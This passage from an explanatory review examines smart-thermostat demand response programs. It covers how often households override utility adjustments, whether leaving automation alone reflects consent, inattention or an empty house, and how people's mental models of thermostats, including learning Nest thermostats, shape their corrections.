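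The link with ordinary habits suggests that some overrides have little to do with the utility. A man who turns the temperature down every day when he gets home at five will do so during an event too, and the log will record an override. Kane and Sharma found that people living alone made an average of 0.9 manual changes a day. Spread evenly over 16 waking hours, that is about 17 changes for every 100 three-hour periods, which is more than the 12.9% override rate. The comparison is rough, since changes bunch together at certain hours and some of them raise a summer setpoint. But it shows that the raw rate doesn't measure how many overrides an event causes. To measure that, researchers would need to compare events with equally hot afternoons when the utility did nothing.

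Past overrides also predict future ones. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data* (2022), from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, analyzed about 5,000 US households enrolled in demand flexibility events. A history of overriding was a critical predictor. Other predictors were previous exposure to events, indoor and outdoor temperature, and housing type, with semi-detached houses generally having the highest override rates. These results don't show that overriding once makes people more likely to do it again, because a household with a weak air conditioner or a newborn would have the same reason to override every time.

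The evidence on event length is mixed. In the National Grid pilot, three times as many participants left an eight-hour event as a three-hour one. Much of that difference would arise even if the hourly rate of leaving stayed constant, because a longer event gives people more time to leave. If 10% of households leave in the first three hours and the rest continue to leave at the same hourly rate, about 25% will have left after eight. By contrast, *Quantifying the Impact of Participant Override Behavior on a Summer Demand Response*, which used data from 403 ecobee thermostats in Southern California Edison's 2019 program, found similar override behavior in events of different lengths.

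Hot weather may give people more reason to refuse a utility's thermostat adjustment, but it also means that more of them have their air conditioning on and can take part. In a small California trial, Bourg and colleagues tested 75 thermostats of two brands in 63 homes between February 2023 and July 2025. The trial was part of CalFlexHub, a state-funded research program run by Berkeley Lab. Across 54 events, they distinguished opt-outs from rejections. In an opt-out, the customer or another smart home system changed the setpoint or mode before the event ended. In a rejection, the thermostat never began the event, for example because it was switched off. In tests of one brand, opt-outs held steady as the weather got hotter, but rejections fell and more thermostats completed the event.

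The trial casts some doubt on the common claim that precooling reduces opt-outs. During two summer test periods, opt-outs were slightly higher on days with precooling than on days without it, though with so few homes the difference may be chance. In interviews, participants reported feeling the heat more when an event followed precooling, and one described a "larger than typical temperature swing". People who opted out tended to overcorrect, setting the thermostat about a degree cooler than before the event.

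The researchers' explanation fits the spring 2025 test less well. In that test, they sent a new setpoint every hour, and participants received up to seven notifications per event. No thermostat completed all of its signals on any test day. Bourg and colleagues attribute this to notification fatigue, but rejections were unusually common, and they report that this brand rejected a signal only when the thermostat was not in cooling mode. Many thermostats would be out of cooling mode in mild May weather. Sending more signals also gives each thermostat more chances to miss one.

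A count of overrides leaves out thermostats that reject the utility's signals. Many of the thermostats that consistently rejected signals belonged to people who ran them by hand. One of the two brands has a permanent hold that blocks the utility's adjustments, and none of the people interviewed about that brand had noticed the event notifications. A household that used the hold and didn't notice the notifications could avoid every event of the summer without knowing that any had occurred.

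### What overrides cost the utility

Researchers agree more closely on how many people override than on how much overrides shrink the power reduction. Sarran and colleagues found that overrides shrank the planned reduction by roughly an eighth, a share similar to the override rate. Bourg and colleagues cite that study's figures for California, where 14.8% opted out and the reduction fell by the same percentage. *Quantifying the Impact of Participant Override Behavior on a Summer Demand Response* also found that about 15% of participants left, but estimated that this cut the savings in half.

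A household that overrides an event can use more electricity than it would have without the event, because its air conditioner then has to remove the heat that has built up. Tomat and colleagues simulated several real households' thermostat settings in the same model house, using Toronto weather. The air conditioning averaged 2.12 kilowatts between 3 p.m. and 6 p.m. without an event and 0.68 kilowatts when the residents let the event run. With the settings of a household that quit half an hour early, it averaged 1.09 kilowatts, which preserved about 70% of the saving. With the settings of a household that quit after one hour and chose a temperature 9°F below the event setpoint, it averaged 2.80 kilowatts.

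Even so, 15% of homes seem unlikely to cancel half the savings. If 100 homes would each save 1 kilowatt-hour and 15 of them override, the other 85 still save 85 kilowatt-hours. To bring the total down to 50, each of the 15 would have to use 2.3 kilowatt-hours more than on a day with no event. The worst household in the Toronto simulation used only about 0.5 kilowatt-hours more for every kilowatt-hour that a compliant one saved. Overriders in California may have had much larger air conditioners or hotter houses, but the lower estimate seems more plausible, and it comes from a much larger set of thermostats.

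In *Participant Overrides Can Halve the Reliability Value of Direct Load Control Programs* (2023), Wildstein, Craig and Vaishnav estimated how much overrides reduce a program's reliability value, meaning its contribution to preventing power shortages. They found little effect for one-hour events but a reduction of up to 60% for events of three or four hours. Overrides accumulate during an event, so the utility loses the most in the final hour. Under the rules Sacramento's utility follows, a program's contribution depends on its weakest hour out of four, so large savings early on can't make up for small ones at the end.

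Sacramento's utility responded by staggering its events, so that homes that start later make up for the savings that others no longer provide. Liddell and colleagues report that, on one day in 2025, the utility also grouped customers by past savings. Those who had saved power for only the first two hours of earlier events got a two-hour event.

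## When people leave the automation alone, is it consent or inattention?

In two Canadian field experiments, households seldom overrode automation that cut their power use for a few hours, but the researchers explained this differently. Blonz and colleagues, who studied ecobee owners in Ontario, concluded that people were willing to give up a little comfort to save money. Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Take the Load Off*, concluded that what people do depends mainly on how much time, effort and attention it takes. A low override rate is a sign that households approve if they are trading comfort for money, but it mostly reflects the system's default if acting is too much trouble.

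### How to tell the explanations apart

Suppose a utility raises a woman's cooling setpoint by 3°F from 5 p.m. to 8 p.m., and she leaves it alone. The thermostat log would look the same whether she read the notice and decided the change was fine, missed the notice but would have refused if she had seen it, or was out until nine and wasn't affected.

Researchers can try to separate these explanations by changing the stakes, people's attention or the default, and checking whether behavior changes too.

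| What changes | If people consent | If people aren't paying attention | If there is nothing to object to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The house gets hotter, or the reward gets larger | Overrides rise with the heat and fall with the reward | Overrides barely change until the heat is hard to ignore | Overrides stay rare, because nobody feels the heat |
| People look at what the automation is doing | Overrides stay about the same | Overrides rise | Overrides stay about the same |
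| Doing nothing now means refusing | Most people act to accept | Most people do nothing, and so refuse | Most people do nothing, and so refuse |

The last row holds only if acting takes almost no effort. Someone who is paying attention and wants the savings may still not bother to open an app at 5 p.m. to get them.

Inattention can also be sensible. The ecobee feature that Blonz and colleagues tested saved a household about 22 to 29 Canadian cents on a summer weekday. Someone who spent one minute a day deciding whether to accept the adjustment would earn C$13 to C$17 an hour, even if every decision were worth the full amount. Economists call it rational inattention when people ignore a choice because considering it would take more effort than it is worth. Such a person may be happy with the automation overall without having judged what it did on any particular afternoon.

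### Saving power by default

Bailey and colleagues worked with a large Canadian electric utility, which emailed about 306,000 customers and advertised a phone app that shows electricity use. About 9,000 households joined. The researchers picked 1,661 homeowners from this group who lived in or near a major city and had an electric water heater, electric baseboard heaters or a fast car charger. They randomly assigned these households to one of three programs or to comparison groups that had no events.

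In the Central program, the utility turned down the heating, switched off the water heater and delayed car charging during each event. Households could cancel this for all their devices beforehand by pressing a button in the app. During the event they could still release devices one at a time, and changing the temperature was enough to release a thermostat.

Households in the Tech program got the same remote-control equipment but had to use it themselves. They could turn off a water heater or a charger with two clicks, but could not schedule this in advance. They also had to remember to turn it back on, unless they had scheduled that. Households in the Manual program got no control equipment and had to turn things off by hand. All three programs sent the same kind of notice 21 hours and two hours before an event, and paid the same rewards.

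Each event lasted three hours on a weekday morning or evening, and the events ran from February 2022 to June 2023. Each household had three or four in a typical month, on its own random schedule, so the researchers could compare households with and without an event at the same hour and in the same weather. They could also compare each household with itself on days without an event.

| | Central | Tech | Manual |
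|---|---|---|---|
| If the household did nothing | The utility cut its power use | Nothing changed | Nothing changed |
| Households that joined (share of those invited) | 177 (42%) | 184 (48%) | 242 (59%) |
| Average cut in electricity use during events | 26.3% | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| Average cut when the household didn't open the app that day | 21.8% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Average cut when it did | 24.6% | 5.9% | 5.6% |

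(Both of the Central app figures are below 26.3% because the researchers calculated them differently, by estimating each household's response separately and averaging the results.)

Remote control made no measurable difference by itself, since Tech households saved no more than Manual ones. Central and Tech households had the same equipment, notices and rewards, but the cut was about five times as large in Central households, where it happened automatically by default.

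This makes the Central program's low opt-out rate weak evidence of consent. Households opted out only 4% of the time, counting each device in each event separately. Taken alone, that figure could suggest that people nearly always agree to have their devices turned down, while the Tech results could suggest that they nearly always refuse. Both can't be right, because the researchers randomly assigned similar households to the two programs, and most people seem to have accepted whichever outcome required nothing of them.

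Differences in who joined can't explain Central's larger cut. Households could decline the invitation, so those who disliked the idea of utility control may have stayed out of the Central program. But across all invited households, including those that never joined, the average cut was still 13.7% for Central, against 3.7% for Tech and 2.8% for Manual.

People who do act can cut their power use a lot. Bernard, Metcalfe and Schein (2026), in *Critical Peak Rewards*, studied a British program that paid customers to use less power during 16 events in the winter of 2023–24. Customers who opted into the events cut their demand by 23.1%, close to the Central figure. But the British figure covers only people who chose to take part, while the Tech program's 4.8% also includes everyone who ignored the notice.

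In the Canadian experiment, matching the automation's savings took persistence. Only 11% of Tech households and 8% of Manual ones were among the top quarter of savers across the three programs, compared with 63% of Central households. The top Tech and Manual savers opened the app on 54% and 60% of days, respectively, while the top Central savers opened it on 32%.

### Did people object when they looked?

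Central households saved slightly more on days when they opened the app, which had the opt-out button, than on other days (24.6% against 21.8%). If they had left the automation alone only because they hadn't noticed it, some should have opted out once they opened the app, making savings smaller on those days. The higher savings therefore favor consent, or at least count against the idea that many people would have refused if they had looked.

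The app data are not conclusive, because households chose when to open the app. Someone who has already decided to save power that evening may open it to watch their usage fall. People could also opt out at the wall thermostat without touching their phones, and the researchers would have counted that as a day without the app. People can also learn about an event from a notification on a locked screen without opening the app.

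The app figures also show that the default mattered even when households opened the app. The Central program saved 19.8 percentage points more than the Tech program when households didn't open the app, and 18.7 points more when they did. If the default worked only because people never looked, the gap should have shrunk much more. Some people may have opened the app for another reason without noticing the event. For the rest, effort or indifference explains the gap better than ignorance. A Tech resident could know about the event, have the controls in hand and still decide that saving a dollar or two wasn't worth a cold living room or another chore.

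An end-of-trial survey is consistent with this. Bailey and colleagues asked participants how often the events they noticed had been worth their time. After controlling for program, income and appliances, households that answered "always" had cut their use by about 15 percentage points more than those that answered "never". Households earning C$150,000 or more had cut it by about 10 points less than those earning under C$50,000, perhaps because a dollar or two matters less to them. However, households that cut their use more were also paid more, which gave them a reason to call the events worthwhile.

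### Why a larger reward may have changed nothing

Larger rewards made no detectable difference in any of the programs. On ordinary evenings, households earned C$1 for cutting their use by 10%, C$2 for 30% and C$3 for 50%. On randomly chosen "high" evenings, they earned C$3 and C$6 for the two larger cuts. Central households saved 25.3% on ordinary evenings and 27.2% on high ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The small differences in the other two programs could be chance too.

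This result fits both explanations. It suggests inattention, since people who weigh up each event should respond to a better offer, but the test was weak. The payment for a 10% cut stayed at C$1, so a household that saved 26% earned the same on both kinds of evening. In the Central program, people already opted out so rarely that the rate had little room to fall. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that a larger increase might have worked, but point out that their rewards were already in line with the highest prices in wholesale electricity markets.

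### Most opt-outs involved the thermostat

Thermostat adjustments made up 90% of opt-outs in Central households. If half of the controlled devices had been thermostats, an overall opt-out rate of 4% would mean a rate of about 7% for thermostats and less than 1% for everything else. The true rates depend on how many of each device the homes had, but the difference is probably large.

This is what we would expect if people often had nothing to object to. A tank of hot water usually stays hot for three hours, and a car that starts charging at eight instead of five will still be ready by morning. People are more likely to notice a room getting colder. The 4% average combines a device whose effects people can feel with others whose effects most of them would never notice.

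Convenience may have contributed too. Turning the thermostat up counted as opting out, while releasing a water heater or charger meant using the app or going to the switch on the device. People would also have made some of those thermostat changes anyway.

The opt-out rate would probably be more informative if utilities reported it separately for each device. A rate near zero for water heaters is weak evidence that people approve of utility control. A low rate for thermostats would be much stronger evidence if it came from homes where someone was awake and the temperature had fallen noticeably.

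### A small change that many people never felt

Blonz and colleagues could make roughly this distinction because they had data on both temperature and movement. They studied a feature of eco+ that responds to Ontario's electricity prices, which in summer are highest from 11 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays. The feature can cool the house beforehand and then raise the setpoint by 1°F to 4°F during the expensive hours. Owners choose how strongly it responds on a scale from 1 (off) to 5, and the default is 4.

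In August 2019, ecobee invited 1,319 households, chosen at random from 2,133, to turn on eco+. All of them had owned an ecobee for at least a year, and none knew they were in an experiment. About 80% enrolled. But to activate the price feature, they also had to name their electricity provider and confirm that they paid time-varying prices, and only 367 households completed both steps. Blonz and colleagues suspect that many people didn't know the answers and skipped the questions. Most of these households missed out on the price feature through the same reluctance to act that may keep people from disabling features they already have.

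The researchers compared everyone invited with everyone not invited, then scaled up the difference to estimate the effect in homes where the feature was on. The feature raised the average setpoint by 1.7°F during the expensive hours. Air conditioners ran about seven minutes less per hour, a reduction of 88%.

To measure discomfort, the researchers compared the indoor temperature with the household's usual setpoint for that hour in July, before the feature existed. They counted the difference only in hours when a sensor detected movement. The feature increased discomfort by 0.2°F on average. Among the third of homes with the most daytime movement, the increase was about 0.6°F. In the other two-thirds, it was indistinguishable from zero, although their air conditioners also ran less.

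Blonz and colleagues admit that this contrast is partly built into the measure, since an empty house has nobody in it to feel uncomfortable. But it is also the main reason to be careful about reading consent into these results. When people are out from eight to six, not overriding the feature at two is neither approval nor neglect. Even people who were home all day may not have noticed a difference of 0.6°F.

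### How often did people override it?

Blonz and colleagues report overrides on about 5% of summer weekdays. They counted a day if someone changed the temperature by hand between 11 a.m. and 5 p.m. and no manual setting was already in effect at 10 a.m. The share was above 6% on days when the outdoor temperature exceeded 80°F and 2.8% on days when it stayed at or below 70°F.

This rate covers the whole sample, including homes that never had the feature, and is about the same as it was before ecobee released the feature. It therefore mostly reflects how often people in Ontario overrode their own schedules on a summer afternoon, not the share of days on which they rejected the feature. Blonz and colleagues don't report whether the feature made overrides more common, although random assignment gave them a good way to test this. An increase would have suggested that people noticed the warmer afternoons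 and minded them.

More than twice as many people intervened on hot days as on cool ones, so the effort of overriding did not stop everyone. This supports the view that people respond to how much an adjustment affects their comfort. But it doesn't show whether households considered each adjustment or ignored the notices and thought about the thermostat only when they got too hot.

When people did override the feature, they appear to have undone its effect completely. Without an override, the feature raised the setpoint by 1.7°F. During overrides, the estimated effect was a decrease of 0.4°F, which was indistinguishable from zero. The feature also appeared to reduce air conditioning by about seven minutes an hour without an override and by less than one minute during overrides, but those estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance.

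People could override the automation, and doing so had the intended effect. This doesn't show why they left it alone on other days.

### People rarely changed the intensity setting

The intensity setting might be a better guide than overrides to what people thought of the feature, because it controls what the feature does every day, while an override affects only one afternoon. Blonz and colleagues recorded the first and last settings of 1,151 thermostats enrolled in eco+, with data ending in January 2020. The average stayed just below the default of 4.

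Of these thermostats, 72% ended on the setting they started with, 15% ended lower and 12% ended higher. Seventy-six, or about 7%, were on at the start and off at the end. A further 100 were off on both the first and last days. The comparison uses only those two days, so the 72% would include anyone who tried another setting and went back.

Roughly four in ten households had apparently chosen their own setting during setup or soon afterward, although the average makes it look as if almost everyone accepted the default. 664 thermostats, or 58%, started at the default of 4. Another 253 started at 5, the most aggressive setting, and 142 started at 1, which is off.

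Those households were also slightly less likely to change their minds. About 77% of the thermostats that started on some other setting ended there, compared with 69% of those that started on the default. This suggests that people leave their own decisions alone at least as much as the manufacturer's. Both groups may have been satisfied, or it may be that hardly anyone reopens a settings menu, whoever chose the setting.

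The changes people made offer some support for consent. People changed the default setting on 205 thermostats, lowering it on 116 and raising it on 89, even though only one higher setting was available. If they had learned from experience that the feature was a nuisance, nearly all of them should have turned it down, but at least some had apparently paid attention and wanted more of it.

### Is it more than default bias?

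Blonz and colleagues argue that their results "do not just reflect a default bias". They reason that people override their thermostats often enough to show that it isn't too much effort, but the overrides are still rare enough for the feature to save energy.

At some point in the study, 1,649 of the 2,133 households (77%) overrode the thermostat during the expensive hours, typically as the room was becoming uncomfortably warm. These households knew how to change the temperature, so they weren't stuck with the default.

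However, this shows only that people will correct a room that feels wrong, not that they knew the software had changed the setpoint or that they considered the bargain and accepted it. Someone who comes home to a hot house and turns the temperature down would do the same if a bad schedule had caused the heat. And if most people never felt the adjustment, their leaving it alone doesn't show how much discomfort they would accept for 22 to 29 cents.

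The evidence about disabling is also weaker than it looks. The researchers write that people did not disable the feature "in the longer run", and they expect it to go on saving energy in later summers. They tracked the settings for almost six months, but the feature stopped activating in October, when people no longer needed air conditioning. It could annoy owners for only about the first two months, and after that they had no reason to think about it. Most of the 1,151 thermostats probably never ran the price feature, because their owners hadn't supplied the electricity details. The share of people who switched eco+ off, 7%, is therefore not a reliable measure of how many would reject the price feature after living with it.

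A direct test would have assigned the default at random, for example by starting half of ecobee's customers on 2 and half on 4. If both groups had drifted toward the same settings, their final choices would have reflected what people wanted, but if most people had stayed where ecobee put them, the choices would have reflected the default. The closest thing to this test is the comparison between Bailey's Central and Tech programs, where the default made a very large difference. Departing from the default took more effort there, though, because Tech households had to act at every event, whereas an ecobee owner would have to change the setting only once.

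The claim holds in a narrow sense, because some people noticed and acted. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining inaction was due to approval, habit or empty houses. Neither the 5% of days with an override nor the 72% of settings that stayed unchanged can settle this, because we would expect roughly the same numbers under any of these explanations.

### Agreeing not to think about it

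Some people say they don't want to have to think about the automation. For *Fragmented, Not Broken*, Lee-Babineaux and Korb interviewed 19 homeowners in 11 US states in late 2025. Each was enrolled in at least two energy programs, such as thermostat events, managed car charging or payments for using a home battery. The participants also recorded their screens as they used the apps. Every program that ran events let participants override an event.

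Seven of the 19 preferred to set the programs up and forget them. They were highly satisfied even when they couldn't tell which program was adjusting their devices. One participant was pleased to save "without hardly thinking about it". For these people, consent and inattention are hard to separate, because they had agreed to an arrangement that wouldn't need their attention.

That kind of consent is usually conditional. Participants put up with separate apps and confusing messages as long as they stayed comfortable and believed they were benefiting. One said that if a program cost more than it saved or became a hassle, "then I'm out".

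Comfort is a fairly easy condition to enforce, because people notice when they are too hot without checking anything. A condition about money is harder to enforce. Payments arrived as bill credits, prepaid cards, deposits or annual payouts, and many participants had no clear view of the total, though a few kept spreadsheets. Someone who intends to quit when a program stops paying off could easily fail to notice that it has.

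Participants were also often unsure whether the utility, the manufacturer or they had made an adjustment. One household had consented to two programs, but nobody had asked its members about combining them. A thermostat event began cooling the house in advance while the other program was draining the battery, and the household ended up uncomfortable and short of stored power at the most expensive time of day.

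The study can't show how common any of this is. Lee-Babineaux and Korb recruited people through paid research platforms and accepted only those already enrolled in several programs, so they probably reached unusually willing customers. They also partnered on the research with Uplight, a company that sells energy programs to utilities.

### Does having an override make people accept automation?

An override could matter a great deal to people who never use it. A couple caring for an elderly parent might join a thermostat program only because they could cancel an event on a bad day. If that day never comes, their override rate will be zero. A utility that removed the override because few people used it might therefore lose customers.

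Control may matter when people decide whether to join. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2018) write in *Promoting acceptance of direct load control programs in the United States* that customers' concern about losing control has slowed the adoption of direct load control. But the interviews offer little direct evidence that an override relieves this concern. Lee-Babineaux and Korb conclude that people's tolerance depends partly on keeping a basic sense of agency, yet they describe only one participant who specifically valued the override, for times when the household's needs came first, and participants talked much more about money.

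Survey research also suggests that other features matter a lot. For *What Will You Accept?*, Liepold and Madlener surveyed 10,346 people in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, asking them to choose between hypothetical direct load control programs. Payment and the type of device under control influenced acceptance most, according to Liepold's conference abstract, *Eliciting Occupants' Preferences for Direct Load Control in Residential Buildings*. The importance of the device fits the behavior of Bailey's participants, who left their water heaters and chargers to the utility far more readily than their thermostats. However, the survey respondents didn't have to live with the effects of the programs they chose, such as a cold room.

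Enrollment in Bailey's experiment is the closest evidence from a real program. When the utility offered to control people's devices itself, 42% of the invited households took part, compared with 48% when it offered the same equipment for them to control. The difference was small enough that it could be chance. Letting the utility take charge evidently put off few households, at least when they could take back control at any time. But every Central household had that right, so the experiment can't show how many would have joined without it. To find out, a utility would have to invite randomly chosen customers to a program with an override and the rest to the same program without one.

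## Do people understand the automation well enough to correct it?

Most people understand a thermostat well enough to make a room warmer or cooler. Fewer can predict the other effects of their correction, especially if the thermostat learns from it. Psychologists use the term "mental model" for a person's working idea of how a system behaves and why. An inaccurate mental model can still be useful, but a bad one can lead people to make a problem worse even when they notice it and act promptly.

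### Is a thermostat like a gas pedal?

*Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (Kempton, 1986) describes two mental models that Americans had of the thermostat. Kempton interviewed 30 Michigan households about energy in general, then held eight more interviews, with 12 people in total, mainly about comfort and thermostats. Some people held what he called the feedback theory, in which the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to keep the room near the setpoint. Heating engineers consider this simplified but essentially correct. Others held the valve theory, in which the thermostat controls how much heat comes out, as a faucet controls water.

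The fullest account of the valve theory came from Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, who compared the dial to a gas pedal. When he was cold, he might turn the dial up high to get a lot of hot air quickly, then turn it down after a while. He thought a house stayed at a steady temperature because someone had set the dial so that the heat coming in matched the heat escaping.

Suppose a woman who thinks like Bill comes home to a house at 60°F and wants it at 68°F. Her furnace runs at a single speed and warms the house by 4°F an hour. (A real house warms more slowly as it gets hotter, but this doesn't affect the comparison.)

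| Time since she changed the setpoint | House temperature if she chose 68°F | House temperature if she chose 80°F |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 64°F | 64°F |
| 2 hours | 68°F, and the furnace stops | 68°F, and the furnace keeps running |
| 3 hours | About 68°F | 72°F |
| 4 hours | About 68°F | 76°F |

The higher setting doesn't get her to 68°F any sooner, and it keeps the furnace running after she is warm enough. At 76°F she is too hot, so she turns the dial down to 55°F, still treating it as a valve. If the house then loses 2°F an hour, it takes four hours to return to 68°F and keeps cooling until she is cold and turns the dial up again. The first of her three corrections caused the other two, which she would have avoided by setting the thermostat to 68°F at the start.

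Something like this may have happened in a New Jersey house where Princeton researchers recorded the thermostat setting every hour. In a sample of a few days in 1976, the setting changed at least hourly when someone was likely to be awake, and over two years it ranged from 61°F to 85°F. Kempton thought the residents probably held the valve theory, but he had not interviewed them, and he pointed out that a family disagreement about the temperature could produce the same pattern. The reverse mistake is also possible. Bill sometimes chose the final temperature and waited because he considered rushing the heat "sinful", so on those days his settings would have looked like those of someone who held the feedback theory.

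Some people adjust their heating too rarely for a log of their settings to show how they think it works. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* examined 12 months of radiator settings from 47 flats and classed about a quarter of the households as having little or no interaction with the controls.

Kempton estimated that 25–50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory, but he had little evidence. Two of his 12 interviewees described it in full and at least three more in part. In a Welsh study of 38 new houses, 62% of residents said that turning the thermostat up full would warm a cold house faster. Among 43 college students in Massachusetts, between 24% and 46% said they would turn the dial past the temperature they wanted, depending on which questions they had answered beforehand. That wide range suggests many people hold both theories and use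 whichever one the situation brings to mind, as Kempton also suspected.

The valve theory is also more accurate for some heating systems than for others. Some heat pumps switch on electric backup heating when the house is more than about 2°F below the setpoint. With these heat pumps, raising the setpoint a lot does warm the house faster, though it usually costs more.

### A wrong theory can give good advice

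Kempton argued that the valve theory often leads people to do the right thing. It implies that they should turn the heat up in colder weather. The feedback theory implies that this is unnecessary, but the thermostat holds the temperature steady only where it is installed. Rooms at the far end of a drafty house can get colder, and turning up the heat helps. The valve theory also implies that someone coming in from the cold should choose a high setting. This doesn't make the furnace work harder, but the walls and furniture are still cold when the air reaches 68°F, so the person may feel more comfortable if the air gets a little warmer than that for a while.

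The valve theory even leads to better decisions about night setbacks, which save more energy than most other changes a household can make with a thermostat. According to the theory, a lower setting means less heat and therefore less fuel. One woman told Kempton that her husband disagreed with this conclusion. He accepted that the thermostat switches the furnace on and off, and reasoned that reheating everything in the house from 55°F to 65°F in the morning would take more fuel than staying at 65°F all night. He overlooked that a cooler house loses less heat through its walls, so the furnace has less heat to replace overall.

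The husband understood the thermostat better than Bill did, but he would have made a worse decision about his heating costs. To make a good correction, a person needs a theory that predicts the result of that particular action. Kempton worried that converting everyone to the feedback theory might increase energy use overall if it led people to give up setbacks.

People don't easily switch from one theory to another either. During the interview, Bill worked out a version of the feedback theory to explain why his parents' furnace switched itself on and off at night. Seven months later, he told Kempton that he had forgotten it and had probably gone back to using the thermostat as before. Three other people said they had repeatedly failed to persuade their spouses that turning the dial up high doesn't heat the house faster.

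### How an override becomes training data

With a learning thermostat, people also have to predict what the software will learn from their adjustments. The woman's choice of 80°F affects one evening on an ordinary thermostat, but a learning thermostat can add her mistake to its schedule.

Yang and Newman studied how people coped with this on the first Nest, which cost $249 at launch, compared with $30–40 for a standard programmable thermostat. Between February and September 2012, they interviewed 23 people from 19 households, nearly all by phone, for about 45 minutes at a time. In ten of the households, the person mainly in charge of the thermostat also kept a diary for three weeks, recording when people came and went, what they changed, and how they reacted to the Nest. Each week, the diary keepers uploaded screenshots of the thermostat's schedule and its record of when the heating or cooling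 had run, so the researchers could compare what people thought the thermostat was doing with what it had done.

Eight of the ten diarists had owned their Nest for less than three weeks when they started, so the diaries mostly describe the period when the software was building its first schedule. Yang and Newman recruited partly through social media and by contacting people who had posted about their Nest, and their sample was mostly male, affluent and keen on new technology. Of the 19 people mainly in charge of a thermostat, 12 worked in software, web or interaction design. This group was probably better able than most owners to work out what a learning thermostat was doing.

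The manufacturer did not publish the learning method, but Yang and Newman's description and Google's later help pages outline it. Suppose a man usually cools his house to 76°F and has a guest who feels hot.

1. At 7 p.m. on Wednesday, he lowers the setpoint to 71°F. The air conditioner starts, and as far as he is concerned, he has finished.
2. The software records the new temperature, the day and the time. On the model that Yang and Newman studied, changes to the controls were the only behavior from which it learned preferences. It did not take account of guests, humidity or the weather outside.
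3. The software revises the schedule. The first Nest took about a week to build an initial schedule and kept adapting it afterward. After the early period, older Nests learn only from changes that recur.
4. On a later evening, the thermostat switches to 71°F at 7 p.m. by itself, although the guest has gone home.
5. If the man changes it back to 76°F, the software records that too. If he is out or doesn't notice, 71°F stays in the schedule.

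The first Nest thermostat gave users no convenient way to change the temperature for one evening without also changing the schedule. They could turn the learning off altogether, or find the new schedule entry later and delete it.

### Exception or preference?

A software designer in California chose a lower temperature for his pregnant daughter's visit, and his Nest learned it as a regular setting. In February 2012 he told Yang and Newman that the Nest worked well and seemed to understand how warm he liked the house. By August, he was thinking of removing it. "I can't train it to make different assumptions", he said. He also complained that it followed a clock, even though his household didn't.

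If the thermostat learned only from changes that recur, it would ignore those made for a guest who comes for one evening. But this would not have solved the man's problem if he had lowered the temperature every day of his daughter's visit, because a week of exceptions looks the same in the thermostat's records as the first week of a new habit. If the software waited longer, someone who starts a new job and gets up an hour earlier would have to correct the heating for weeks before the schedule caught up.

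Another participant complained that the Nest paid too little attention. This person had set it to 75°F for the evening, but the thermostat later changed the temperature. The participant called it "arrogant" and wanted a way to make it less so. Yang and Newman don't explain the change, but the cause may have been simpler than faulty learning. If the 75°F setting was only a temporary hold, a schedule entry for 9 p.m. would have canceled a setting chosen at 8. Either way, the participant had expected 75°F to last all night and couldn't tell why it hadn't.

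More sensors would help with some of these errors. A thermostat that could detect visitors might have ignored the changes made for the daughter. But a household might also want a guest's preferred temperature whenever that guest is there, and Yang and Newman argue that some events are too rare to form a pattern, however much data is collected. The person changing the temperature usually knows whether the change is an exception, and Yang and Newman suggest letting people mark it as one.

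People don't always know how long they want a new setting to last when they choose it. Someone who turns the heat up to 70°F on the first cold night of October may not have decided whether that is for tonight or for the winter.

### What has the thermostat concluded?

People also couldn't tell what the Nest had learned from their behavior. One participant wrote in his diary that he didn't know whether it had finished learning, or whether it could predict his return or only react to it. The brief instructions, he wrote, "basically ask for trust, (perhaps before trust is earned)". A software developer wondered how long a new pattern would take to register, whether hourly changes would confuse the thermostat, and how it combined the changes made by different people in his house.

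The answers to these questions determine which correction will work. A software developer who lived alone in Arizona was working at home one afternoon when he noticed the house getting warmer. It had reached about 80°F because his Nest thermostat's Auto-Away feature had treated the house as empty. He set the temperature back to 73°F and turned Auto-Away off. Then, once an hour for the next six hours, he walked past the thermostat to make sure it registered him.

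The walks were unnecessary if turning off Auto-Away had worked, but he wasn't sure it had. A week later he found that the air conditioner had run all day while he was out, and he regretted disabling the feature. He left it off anyway because he expected it to make the same mistake again. He had noticed the problem in time and got his house back to 73°F. But he didn't know how to make the sensor more reliable, so his only lasting fix was to keep Auto-Away off and lose the savings he wanted.

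An optometrist in Texas had the opposite problem, because Auto-Away turned on less often than he wanted. In the first weeks it had come on while people were home, and they had pressed the thermostat to correct it. He guessed that they had done this so often that the Nest had learned not to turn Auto-Away on. Months later, he decided that the Nest was in a bad position for detecting movement. He should have stopped making corrections if the first explanation was right, or moved the thermostat if the second was, but he could only test either explanation by living with the device for longer.

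In a third case, a software designer in Minnesota who had owned a Nest for nine months deleted all the temporary changes it had added to his schedule. The thermostat then stopped learning, and he had to enter everything himself. He thought this was "probably my fault". Deleting the entries may have had some effect that nobody had explained to him. The timing may also have been a coincidence, if the software had by then begun to learn only changes that recurred, as Google describes for older Nests, and his no longer did.

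The hardest errors to correct happened when nobody was home. In four of the ten diary households, Auto-Away failed at least once to turn on while everyone was out, so the system heated or cooled an empty house. One household discovered this only after several days, during the hottest week. People can feel it when a thermostat wrongly treats them as absent, but to notice that it has wrongly treated them as present, they have to check the record of when the system ran. Yang and Newman found that most people paid less attention to that record once they had settled on a schedule.

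### Were most owners satisfied with the learning?

Yang and Newman name nine of their 23 participants as thinking the Nest remembered their settings well enough, though they describe this group as "more than half of the participants." They name another eight for whom the learning did not work well and don't place the remaining six in either group. Nine is slightly more than half of the 17 people they classified. Of the 19 people mainly in charge of a thermostat, eight were satisfied with the learning.

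Most participants still liked the Nest overall and found it a huge improvement on their old thermostat, mainly because the display and phone app were easy to use. Many of the nine had regular routines or kept the temperature fairly constant, and a simple learning method works well for such households. When the software got something wrong, they were willing to fix the schedule by hand.

Participants also managed to do a good deal with only a rough idea of how the thermostat worked. Several concluded that it simply memorized whatever they did. This was incomplete, but it suggested some useful tactics:

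- The designer in Minnesota had spent his first week changing the temperature constantly, for fun, and found that the resulting schedule was "all over the map". He erased it and started again, making no more than about three changes a day.
- One man deleted a clutter of small scheduled changes, so that the thermostat would stop making tiny adjustments all day.
- Another looked at the learned schedule three days after it appeared and rewrote it.
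- A professor entered his schedule himself, because he didn't want the Nest to learn from family members who chose temperatures he thought were extreme.

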